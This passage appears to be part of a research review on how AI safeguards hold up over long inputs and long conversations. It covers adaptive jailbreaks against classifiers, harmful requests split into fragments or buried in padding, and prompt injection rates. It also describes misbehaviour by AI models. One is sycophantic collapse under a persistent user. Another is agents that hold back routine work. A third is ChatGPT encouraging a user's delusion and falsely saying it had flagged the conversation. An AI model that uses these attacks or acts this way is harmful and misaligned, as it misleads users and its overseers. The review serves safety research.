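A defence can do well against a fixed set of attacks and fail against someone who keeps changing the attack until it works. The training experiments by Anil and colleagues and by Ackerman and Panickssery used attacks that followed a fixed recipe. Chen and colleagues also included two attacks that adjust to the model's replies over several turns, and report that the added refusal cut these attacks' success rate to zero on every model, in one case from 100%. They still call for tests against more adaptive attackers. Their inputs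 were also short, averaging about 1,600 to 5,300 tokens depending on the model.

Lowet and Kurzeja used another language model to run two kinds of adaptive attack over several turns. Their adapters raised the share of attacks that failed by about 30 percentage points, while safety instructions in the system prompt had much less effect.

In their work on Beam, Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that an automated attacker had already used successfully. The success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when they counted any attack that the probe flagged by the end of the reply as blocked. But the attacker had received no feedback from the probe and so could not adapt to it, and at least one successful attack still went unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested.

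The Gemini probes did worse when attackers disguised their requests. The rolling-window probe missed 42% of short prompts written this way, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Anthropic's classifiers have faced the most determined human attackers. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to get the newer system to answer eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The testers found one such attack, after 30 hours of work, and none that got answers to all eight. Experts outside the bounty programme had found universal jailbreaks for a previous version, but they needed substantial effort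 and automated tools.

Those results are not broken down by input length. A separate comparison of the probes on recorded jailbreaks truncated every conversation at 20,000 tokens. None of these studies reports an adaptive attack on inputs close to a million tokens.

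## Do safeguards hold when long inputs are ordinary documents and agent records?

Most long inputs come from ordinary work rather than attacks. A lawyer might attach a folder of contracts, or a programmer might leave an agent (a model that works in steps and calls tools) running until the record of its commands and results reaches hundreds of thousands of tokens. If such inputs weaken a model's safeguards, people who never meant to test those safeguards are also at risk.

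Longer inputs can make a model worse at its task, and they can also change how often it refuses. A test that records only whether the model completed a harmful task can't distinguish these effects, because a model that lost track of the task looks as safe as one that refused it. Testers can separate them by also giving the model harmless tasks of similar difficulty at the same lengths.

### How much of the window a model can use

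A model's effective context, the length up to which it still works well, varies by task. It may be many times longer for finding a quotation than for keeping count of something.

In early experiments, models used facts near the beginning or end of an input better than facts in between, a weakness researchers call "lost in the middle". *General Decision Models* (2026) reports the same weakness in three recent models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, which chooses from a fixed set of answers. On inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, all three were least accurate when the sentence they needed was near the middle.

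The leading models now do very well at plain recall, even with much longer inputs. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested two other abilities. State tracking means working out how things stand after a long series of changes, such as which cup hides a ball after many swaps. Pattern learning means predicting a new case from many earlier ones, such as a chess player's next move from a record of past games. At 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and three other commercial models had nearly perfect recall, but they were often no better than simple guessing strategies at tracking cups, piles of coins or orders in a market. Among the open models, some scores on the two abilities fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens.

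The researchers told the models not to use code for the state-tracking tasks. An agent that could write a short program would probably do better at tracking cups and coins, but many real records are less neatly structured.

State tracking matters for safety when a rule depends on what has already happened. Suppose an agent must not delete files that contain customer data, and it has renamed and moved those files several times. It can follow the rule only if it still knows which files they are. If it loses track, it may delete one even though it is as willing to follow the rule as before.

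The size of the decline varies widely between models. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models at eight lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens and averaged the scores, giving more weight to longer inputs. Raising the maximum length from 128,000 tokens to a million lowered a model's overall score by 24.3% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5%, while GLM-4.7, without its reasoning mode, lost 60.5%. Some of these losses may reflect the size of a model's window instead of how well the model used it, because the researchers cut the middle out of any input that didn't fit.

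Some abilities declined much more than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro's retrieval score fell from 85 to 50 out of 100, and GPT-5.2's from 88 to 47, but both models still scored 98 on learning from examples. In a very long input, a model could therefore follow the examples in a many-shot jailbreak as readily as it would in a short one, but be more likely to miss the one sentence that forbids what it is doing. This is a conjecture, because Huang and colleagues used only harmless tasks.

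A model may also score well at a given length only on easy tasks. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that leading models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on the simpler tasks, mostly at 128,000 tokens, but that every model's performance collapsed as the tasks became harder.

Newer models' scores fall less as inputs get longer. In the GraphWalks test, a model has to follow links through a large network written out in its input. The blog Agentpedia, quoting Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, a loss of 13%. The older Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1, a loss of 21%.

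### Harmful tasks surrounded by padding

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, measured ability and refusals in the same experiment. They used AgentHarm, a set of tasks in which an agent needs several tools to do something harmful, such as committing fraud or spreading disinformation. The tools are simulated, so the agent's actions have no effect outside the test. AgentHarm also includes similar but harmless tasks.

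The researchers chose the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to use first. The models could do these tasks without padding, so most later failures had to come from the added text.

They then added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding. The padding was random tokens, passages of fiction, encyclopedia and textbook material on the task's subject, or descriptions of other tasks that the agent was supposed to ignore. It came either before the task, like a record of earlier work, or after it, like material a user adds later. The table shows the results for increasing lengths of random tokens placed after the task.

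| Model | Advertised window in tokens | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell steeply from about 80% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the maximum length | Fell by 10 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding tried |

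GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its original level at 200,000 tokens, and extra refusals explain only part of the fall. The share of harmful tasks the model didn't refuse went from 95% to 60%, a factor of about 0.63. Its performance on harmless tasks halved over the same range, and 0.63 × 0.5 is about 0.32, close to the measured result. This rough calculation assumes that the model lost ability equally on both kinds of task and didn't refuse many of the harmless ones. If so, lost ability contributed slightly more than refusals to the apparent gain in safety.

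Hadeliya and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1-nano 800,000 tokens of random padding, 80% of its context window. The model refused less often than at 200,000 tokens, but its ability had fallen further. So even in a single model, refusals can rise and later fall as the input grows.

Grok 4 Fast's refusals began to fall after about 5,000 tokens of padding. The paper's abstract gives a refusal rate of about 10% with 200,000 tokens of padding, but its results section gives about 40%, half the original level. Either fall is large, but the model did not become more useful to a criminal, because its ability to complete tasks dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. At 200,000 it could not complete even the harmless tasks.

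A model is more dangerous when it refuses less often but remains just as capable. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a mild form of this when its scores on harmful tasks rose slightly with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, possibly because it refused slightly less often.

The content of the padding mattered too. On harmful tasks, GPT-4.1-nano did best with fiction, then with related material, then with random tokens, and worst with descriptions of other tasks. The results with random tokens therefore probably overstate the effect of adding the same amount of readable text. But the record of a long agent session is full of old instructions and unfinished tasks, so it may resemble the task descriptions more than the fiction.

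Padding before the task did less harm than padding after it in both models the researchers compared. They suggest this is because putting the padding first leaves the task description close to where the model starts work.

Some refusals came only after the agent had used a tool. These were a small share of all refusals, but the share grew with context length, especially for Grok 4 Fast. An agent that searches for a victim's details and then declines to write the threatening message has already done part of the harm.

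The study has several limits, most of which Hadeliya and colleagues point out. Because of cost, they tested only four models, none from the Claude family. They didn't use code or tool output as padding, although these fill much of a real agent's context window. They reached some models through an intermediary service, so a provider's filters may have caused some of the refusals. A small language model judged which responses counted as refusals for three of the four models.

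They also suspect that some of the refusals on long inputs had nothing to do with safety training. A model may decline a task after 200,000 random tokens because it can no longer make sense of the input. Developers see related behaviour in much newer models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for programmers, gives advice on agents that ask for unnecessary approvals or hold back routine work, which it calls "caution that builds up". It also warns that the model sometimes stops before finishing a long task. Neither behaviour is a refusal on safety grounds, but a test that counted only completed harmful tasks would score both as good results.

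### Harmful aims that the model has to work out

In Hadeliya and colleagues' experiment, the harmful task was always written out in full. In a long file or a collection of documents, a harmful aim may instead be spread over several passages, none of which reveals it alone. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), Fu, Shahgir and colleagues tested whether models refuse in that case.

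The researchers took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and prepared four versions of each. The control version kept the whole request in one passage. The others split it into two, three or four fragments that the model had to combine to work out the request's aim. The versions with more fragments also required more reasoning, and with four the model had to infer a missing link. The fragments appeared either with no other text or at random places in 16,000 or 64,000 tokens from books. The user's question at the end was neutral and never changed.

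Fu and colleagues' safety score is the share of replies that did not fully carry out the harmful aim, so confused or incomplete answers count as safe, as refusals do. On average, the 15 models scored 100% when the request appeared whole with no other text, and 95% at 64,000 tokens. When the request was split into fragments, they scored 55% with no other text, 43% at 16,000 tokens and 42% at 64,000. Splitting the request lowered the score by 45 percentage points, and adding text to reach 64,000 tokens lowered it by another 13.

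The table shows seven of the 15 models. The figures for fragments are averages over the three split versions.

| Model | Whole request, 64,000 tokens | Fragments, no other text | Fragments, 16,000 tokens | Fragments, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 85% | 71% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 75% | 74% | 71% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100% | 44% | 64% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 81% | 60% | 52% |
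| GPT-oss-120b | 98% | 91% | 58% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 35% | 15% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55% | 27% | 5% | 6% |

Between the shortest and the longest inputs, the score for requests split into fragments fell in 12 of the 15 models and rose in three, one of them by less than a point. GPT-oss-120b was the safest model when the input contained no other text, but at 64,000 tokens it was well behind GPT-5.2 and both Claude models, so a ranking based on short tests would have been misleading. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model that became much less safe as inputs grew longer even when the request appeared whole.

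Loss of ability does not explain these results. Fu and colleagues split harmless requests in the same way and asked the small open model GPT-oss-20b to combine the fragments. It worked out the aim 95% to 100% of the time at every length. With four harmful fragments and 64,000 tokens of text, the same model scored 40% for safety. This problem calls for a different remedy from the errors that Hadeliya and colleagues saw. Better long-context ability should reduce those errors, but it also helps a model put harmful fragments together.

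More reasoning before the answer helped. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b's score for fragments was 12% at its lowest reasoning setting, 40% at the middle one and 63% at the highest. The researchers also read GPT-oss-20b's written reasoning on 16,000-token inputs. In 73% of replies at the lowest setting and 13% at the highest, the model answered unsafely because it combined the fragments without recognising the result as harmful. A provider that reduced reasoning to make long inputs cheaper would remove protection where it had helped most.

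Further safety training also helped, but it made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Fu and colleagues compared a small open model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with two versions trained to be safer using other researchers' methods. The original scored 34% on fragments, the version trained with SafePATH scored 82%, and the one trained with STAR-1 scored 55%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with SafePATH and to 36.4% with STAR-1. These requests came from a test set designed to provoke needless refusals, so the rates in ordinary use would be lower. A larger model might also learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones with fewer needless refusals.

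The fragments are also hard for filters to catch, because a filter that checks each passage separately may find little to flag. This is another reason to judge a model's reply together with the whole input, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do.

### Instructions from strangers

Attached files, web pages and tool results contain text written by people who are neither the user nor the developer. The model receives this text in the same sequence of tokens as its instructions. Markers show where each document or tool result begins and ends. Training teaches the model to treat the text between them as information rather than instructions, but nothing in the way the model processes text guarantees that it will.

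In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model is likely to read, for example as invisible text on a web page. The user has done nothing wrong and may never see the instructions. If the model obeys them, the attacker gains some control over whatever the agent can do, which may include sending messages, running code or reading private files.

A longer window increases exposure to injections because it has room for more documents by more authors. Suppose, for illustration, that each document independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an injection that works. An agent that reads 20 documents of 2,000 tokens each, or 40,000 tokens, has about a 2% chance of reading at least one such injection. If it fills a million-token window with 500 documents of the same length, the chance is about 39%.

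The latest published results are much better than those from early 2026. Anthropic reported in July that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 web-browsing scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In its September *System Card* (2026), Anthropic calls Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external benchmark for these attacks.

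No attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios, but by the 3/*n* rule the true success rate for attacks of the kind tested could still be as high as about 2.3%. The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Results from one setting may also not carry over to another. VentureBeat reported on tests of Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic published in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A long agent session that keeps returning to material an attacker controls gives the attacker many attempts.

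### Short tests and long use

A developer can't test a model's safeguards only on short inputs and allow a fixed margin for longer ones, because in these experiments even the direction of the change depended on the model. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano refused more often and Grok 4 Fast less often. With scattered fragments, GPT-oss-120b's safety score fell by 51 percentage points, while Qwen3-Next-80B's rose by 16. A developer therefore has to test each model at the lengths its customers will use, with harmless tasks as well as harmful ones. Neither Hadeliya and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues tested the leading models of late 2026, and the fragment experiments stopped at 64,000 tokens, about a sixteenth of the window those models offer.

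## How does a model's behaviour change over a long conversation?

Much of the text in a long conversation is the model's own earlier replies, whereas the text in a long document usually comes from people. If one reply departs slightly from the behaviour the developer intended, that departure becomes part of the input for the next reply.

Whether small departures build up depends on how much of each one carries over. Suppose every turn adds a new departure of size 1, and a fraction λ of the existing departure survives into the next turn:

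departure at the next turn = λ × departure at this turn + 1

If λ is 0.8, the departure is about 4.5 after ten turns and never exceeds 5. If λ is 1, the departure is 10 after ten turns and 100 after a hundred. If λ is 1.1, the departure is 16 after ten turns and about 138,000 after a hundred. A 20-turn test would therefore show nearly all of the departure if λ is 0.8, but only a tiny fraction of the departure after a hundred turns if λ is 1.1.

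Researchers use the word "drift" for several changes. A model can stop following an instruction, such as a rule in its system prompt to write formally. It can keep working from a guess that the user has since corrected. It can agree more and more with a user who is wrong. It can also gradually depart from the character that the developer trained, which is called persona drift.

### Forgetting instructions and losing the thread

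*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which models departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. The experimenters suspected a loss of attention to the system prompt, as Lowet and Kurzeja did for long inputs. A 500-token system prompt makes up half the input when the conversation is also 500 tokens long, but only 1% once the conversation reaches 49,500 tokens.

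A model can lose track of a task in as few as two turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions into pieces. One instruction was a maths problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses two every 15 minutes and needs 60. A simulated user first asked only how long the boy would need to get ready, then revealed at most one more fact per turn.

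The 15 models scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. When they received the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95% of their score with the whole instruction, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Their best runs were only 16% worse, but the gap between their good and bad runs more than doubled, so they could often still do the task but much less reliably. They tended to guess the missing facts, propose a full answer too early and then rely on it.

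In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, performance dropped as soon as the instruction was split across two turns, and splitting it further made no major difference to reliability. Restating all the facts in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 77%, still well below the 93% it scored when given the full instruction at once. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop to misunderstanding between user and model rather than a lack of ability. They reduced it by adding a component that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions.

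### Errors that a model copies from itself

A model's own mistakes can also lead it to make more. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning, and reports that Gemma 3 12B worked correctly for longer when it could see only its most recent turns. This remedy suits only tasks that don't depend on older turns. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the same research found that larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but that letting models reason before answering removed it.

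*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) looked for copied errors in real conversations from WildChat. A judge model flagged 14% of 729 GPT-5.2 replies for repeating something unsuitable from an earlier reply. In one example of the problem, a setting meant for one method of mapping data reappeared in code for a different method and caused a bug.

The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and the faults disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. This result was partly guaranteed, since a model can't copy an error that is no longer in its input, but it shows that length alone didn't cause these faults. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often produced answers at least as good as those based on the full history.

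### Giving way to a persistent user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user at the expense of the truth. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured it in conversations of up to 25 turns. One model played a user who was sure of something false and brought a new argument every turn. Of the 200 opening questions, 100 assumed a false fact and 100 assumed a stereotype. A model counted as having collapsed if it stated the false fact or the stereotype as a general truth in its own voice. The table shows how often models had collapsed after 5, 10 and 25 turns.

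| Model | False facts: 5 turns | 10 turns | 25 turns | Stereotypes: 5 turns | 10 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 9% | 15% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 30% | 46% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 41% | 54% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of questions that the model got wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the simulated user and the judge, which could have biased its own results. A human who checked 100 of the verdicts agreed with 88.

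In most collapses, the model still remembered the correct position. DeepSeek V4 Pro at first explained correctly that traffic lights detect the metal in waiting cars. At turn 12 it agreed with the user that they weigh the cars, although it called this a lie in its written reasoning. Tang and colleagues could read the reasoning of some models, and it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of collapses, depending on the model and the type of question.

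The totals in the table could only rise, because each conversation ended at the first collapse. A test for weakening over time must therefore count only the conversations still going. Among these, Claude Sonnet 5 gave way on false facts in 42% during the first five turns, 34% during the next five, 21% during turns 11 to 15, and 7% in each five-turn period after that. A longer conversation gave the user more attempts, but late attempts succeeded less often than early ones. Part of the decline occurred because the questions left at the end were the ones on which the model was firmest, which could hide some weakening on individual questions.

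How the user argued made a large difference. Emotional appeals weakened the model's position 44% of the time, compared with 20% to 26% for other kinds of argument. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed within five turns on 20% of the false facts when the objections followed a fixed script, and on 50% when a simulated user responded to the model's last reply. Tests that replay scripted messages can therefore miss many of these collapses.

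Models show a similar gap between short and long exchanges on medical questions. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), when users offered no evidence, models gave in about 2% of the time in a single turn and 8.7% of the time over several turns. When users cited several fake sources, the single-turn rate rose to 3.1% but the multi-turn rate fell to 5.7%.

Information about the user can increase agreement more than a record of past exchanges does. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that a memory profile of the user increased Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement by 45%, compared with 12% for the user's earlier interactions. For Claude Sonnet 4 the increases were 33% and 2%, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either. Instructions to personalise replies may explain some of the difference.

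### Measuring a model's character

A change in a model's character is harder to score than a wrong answer. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured it from the internal activity of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. At each token, every layer of a model produces thousands of numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space.

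The researchers drew up 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost. For each role, they asked the same 240 questions under each of five system prompts, which gave 1,200 replies. They discarded replies in which the model did not take on the role, then averaged the model's internal activity over the rest to get a point for that role. They did the same for the model's ordinary character, which they call the Assistant.

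The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average of the role points, *r*, to the Assistant's point, *a*:

*v* = *a* − *r*

A reply's position on the axis is how far its activity lies in the direction of *v*. A separate calculation supports this choice of direction. Lu and colleagues left out the Assistant and looked for the direction in which the remaining roles differed most from one another, and they found a similar one. Roles such as reviewer and consultant were at one end, and roles such as ghost and bard were at the other.

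When the researchers pushed the models' activity away from the Assistant's end, the models became more likely to claim a human name and a birthplace. Pushing it towards that end made them more resistant to jailbreaks that assign a harmful role.

### Which conversations cause persona drift

Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed within the Assistant's normal range when the subject was coding or writing, but moved far outside it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI. All three models did this, whichever model played the user. Every subject had the same 15-turn limit, so length can't explain the difference.

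The user's latest message best predicted how close the model's next reply would be to the Assistant. The meaning of that message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model close to the Assistant. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own workings or describe what it experiences moved it away.

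A long conversation can also reverse the effect of a jailbreak. In one case, a jailbreak in the first message made Qwen play a broker who arranges insider trading. After a series of practical questions about investing, the model returned to the Assistant's range, and in half the runs it refused the next harmful request, which was about a fake passport.

The conversation history still matters because it shapes what the user writes next. A person who has just received an intense reply may answer with something more intense, and that message then shifts the model's behaviour further. Much of the feedback may therefore pass through the user, and measuring the model alone would miss it.

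Coding may also be more prone to persona drift than these 15-turn conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long agentic coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves. The benchmark scored each model against its own results with filler text, so length alone does not explain the drift. Compaction did not reliably reset it, but inserting a single "anchor" largely restored the intended tone.

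Persona drift makes harmful replies more likely but doesn't always cause them. Lu and colleagues used the first turn to put Qwen into one of many roles, then made a harmful request in the second. The further the first reply was from the Assistant persona, the more often the model complied, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gave more harmful replies. Models that were closest to the Assistant very rarely gave any.

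### Limiting drift from inside the model

Activation capping stops a model's activity from moving too far from the Assistant. While the model writes, software calculates the position *p* of the activity *h* at selected layers. If *p* is below a threshold τ, the software adds just enough of the axis direction to bring it up to τ:

*h* becomes *h* + (τ − *p*)*v*

Here *v* has a length of one. If τ is 10 and *p* is 7, the software adds 3 units, and if *p* is 12 it changes nothing.

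Lu and colleagues set the threshold at roughly the average position of ordinary Assistant replies. They applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies to role-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

Without capping, these jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave them working about 26% to 35% of the time. The researchers also chose the capping settings partly based on results from these same tests, so the method may work less well on new ones.

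The evidence on gradual drift consists of a few replayed conversations. In one, a simulated user in distress told Llama they wanted to leave the world behind. The original model endorsed the idea, while the capped model recognised signs of serious distress. In another, Qwen told a user with growing delusions that they were not losing touch with reality, but gave more measured replies when capped. Because the researchers reused the original user messages, these replays don't show how a person would have responded to the safer replies.

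### Where conversations end up

If conversations with a model tend to end in the same few ways, a developer could study those end states without testing every path to them. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and removed the part due to the topic. Different models' replies began close together, but each model's replies then moved towards a region of their own. Repeated runs ended in similar places, and the pattern also appeared when neither copy had a side to defend.

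The paper's main measure of separation is weaker evidence than it appears. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's replies. The paper treats any value above 1 as a sign of separation, but the value is always above 1 because the distance includes the spread of both models. Two models with identical habits would score about 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

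Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, and its partners began to do so too. When different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way towards its partner's usual end state, and GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67%. The end state therefore depends on both participants, which limits what a developer can learn about a model's conversations with people by having it talk to itself.

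Ko and Geiping also describe an earlier finding by Anthropic that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbols and very sparse text. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly exaggerated the other's positive tone, so a small bias grew with every turn.

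### Does drift level off?

Some experiments suggest that drift stops growing. In Ko and Geiping's discussions without assigned sides, each model's opinions settled at a steady level instead of growing ever more extreme.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested more directly whether models' behaviour drifts during a conversation. They told models to keep rewriting a passage under fixed rules, while a user made requests that conflicted with those rules, such as adding a personal anecdote. At each of eight turns, they compared each model's probabilities for the next tokens with those of GPT-4.1. The difference fluctuated around a stable level.

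The researchers fitted a line to the changes between turns. In the formula at the start of this section, their results correspond to a λ of about −0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and −0.43 for Llama 3.1 8B. A value near zero means almost nothing carries over from one turn to the next, and a negative value means a large departure tends to be followed by a smaller one. These results are evidence against runaway drift in that task, but eight turns are too few to rule out a slow increase.

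Reminders usually helped. In a second experiment, models played customers of a shop or an airline, and reminders of the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the difference from GPT-4.1 by 6% to 12%. They also raised a judge's rating of how well the models kept to their role and goal from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4. In the rewriting task, however, the estimated stable level for Llama 3.1 70B was slightly higher with reminders than without.

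A stable level of drift can still be unsafe. A model that settled into encouraging a user's delusions would count as stable by this measure. Dongre and colleagues did not study safety-critical conversations and left them to future work.

### What happened in ChatGPT

The experiments with simulated users lasted at most 25 turns, but some people talk to a chatbot for weeks. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that breaks its safety rules after many more messages. OpenAI did not publish how often this happened or after how many messages.

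The best-documented case is Allan Brooks, a ChatGPT user with no history of mental illness. Fortune (2025) reports that his conversation ran to more than a million words over 300 hours. ChatGPT encouraged him to believe that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger, and he spent about three weeks in a state of paranoia. Google's Gemini helped him abandon this belief, perhaps because it had not taken part in the earlier exchange, though it was also a different model.

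Steven Adler, who had led safety projects at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. He reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) that ChatGPT told Brooks the fate of the world was in his hands and urged him to report security flaws to government agencies. When Brooks finally asked it to report the conversation to OpenAI, it said it had flagged the exchange for human review, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which first replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him.

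A million words is about 1.3 million tokens, more than even the million-token windows of late 2026 can hold, so the model can't have had the whole exchange in its window at the end. Recent messages and Brooks's own beliefs probably kept the delusion going, in which case a smaller window might not have stopped it. A single case can't show how much of the harm came from the length of the conversation and how much from its subject, the model or the user's circumstances.

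It is also unclear how common such cases are. An article from Santa Clara University quotes OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. The estimate includes anyone who shows these possible signs, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to them, and it doesn't separate long conversations from short ones.

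OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced training that helps the model notice warning signs as they build up. It also introduced safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier signs of serious risk that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. Starting a new chat may remove the effects of drift, but without such notes it also removes the evidence that a user is in danger. The notes, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time, scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations.

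In tests with long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI also reports that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries.

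OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after the changes, the length of the conversations or the number of tests. It also didn't make clear whether the improvements are relative or in percentage points. A relative improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave very different numbers of unsafe replies. If the figure refers to the share of safe replies, that share was at most 67% before the update, or 50% if the improvement is in percentage points, because it can't exceed 100% afterwards. Either way, at least a third of the earlier replies in the suicide and self-harm tests would not have been the safe response OpenAI intended. These were deliberately difficult cases, so the failure rate in ordinary use was probably much lower.

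## Could a context limit be set, checked and enforced?

Some campaigners want governments to permit only AI systems that developers can show to be bounded. A maximum context length would be an unusually simple bound, because it is a single number and software can check an input against it before the model runs. A regulator would still have to decide what to count and find a way to stop people from changing the limit.

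### What existing proposals would bound

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, wrote *A Narrow Path*, a plan for preventing AI that humans can't control. It made similar demands to the US government in its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments*. Under the heading "No Unbounded AIs", ControlAI asks that nobody develop or deploy AI systems "unless a robust safety case can be made regarding their capabilities of concern". A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

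The submission sets its numerical thresholds in terms of computation and does not mention context length. A developer would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a data centre would need one to run at more than 10^17 operations a second. Companies that build applications on a licensed model would also need a licence. Approval would be automatic if the application closely resembled an approved one and had no significant upgrade in capabilities. ControlAI does not say whether a longer context window would count as such an upgrade.

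A developer could still use a context limit as part of a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a "control argument", the claim that a system's design or settings keep it from exceeding its authorised capabilities. In the paper's example, the system could cause serious harm, but restrictions prevent it from doing so. The argument also depends on the assumption that nobody will remove the restrictions or steal the weights. An argument based on a context limit would depend on the same assumption.

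A context limit would need two kinds of evidence. A developer might prove by examining the software that no input longer than 100,000 tokens ever reaches the model, but only testing could show that the model behaves acceptably up to that length.

*Bounded AI might be viable*, an essay from early 2025, proposes bounding a system's effects instead of its inputs. A Bounded AI could have large effects only within a chosen domain, and constraints would prevent it from doing large damage within that domain. One example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. The essay calls an AI unbounded if nobody can justify an upper limit on its capabilities that would rule out catastrophe.

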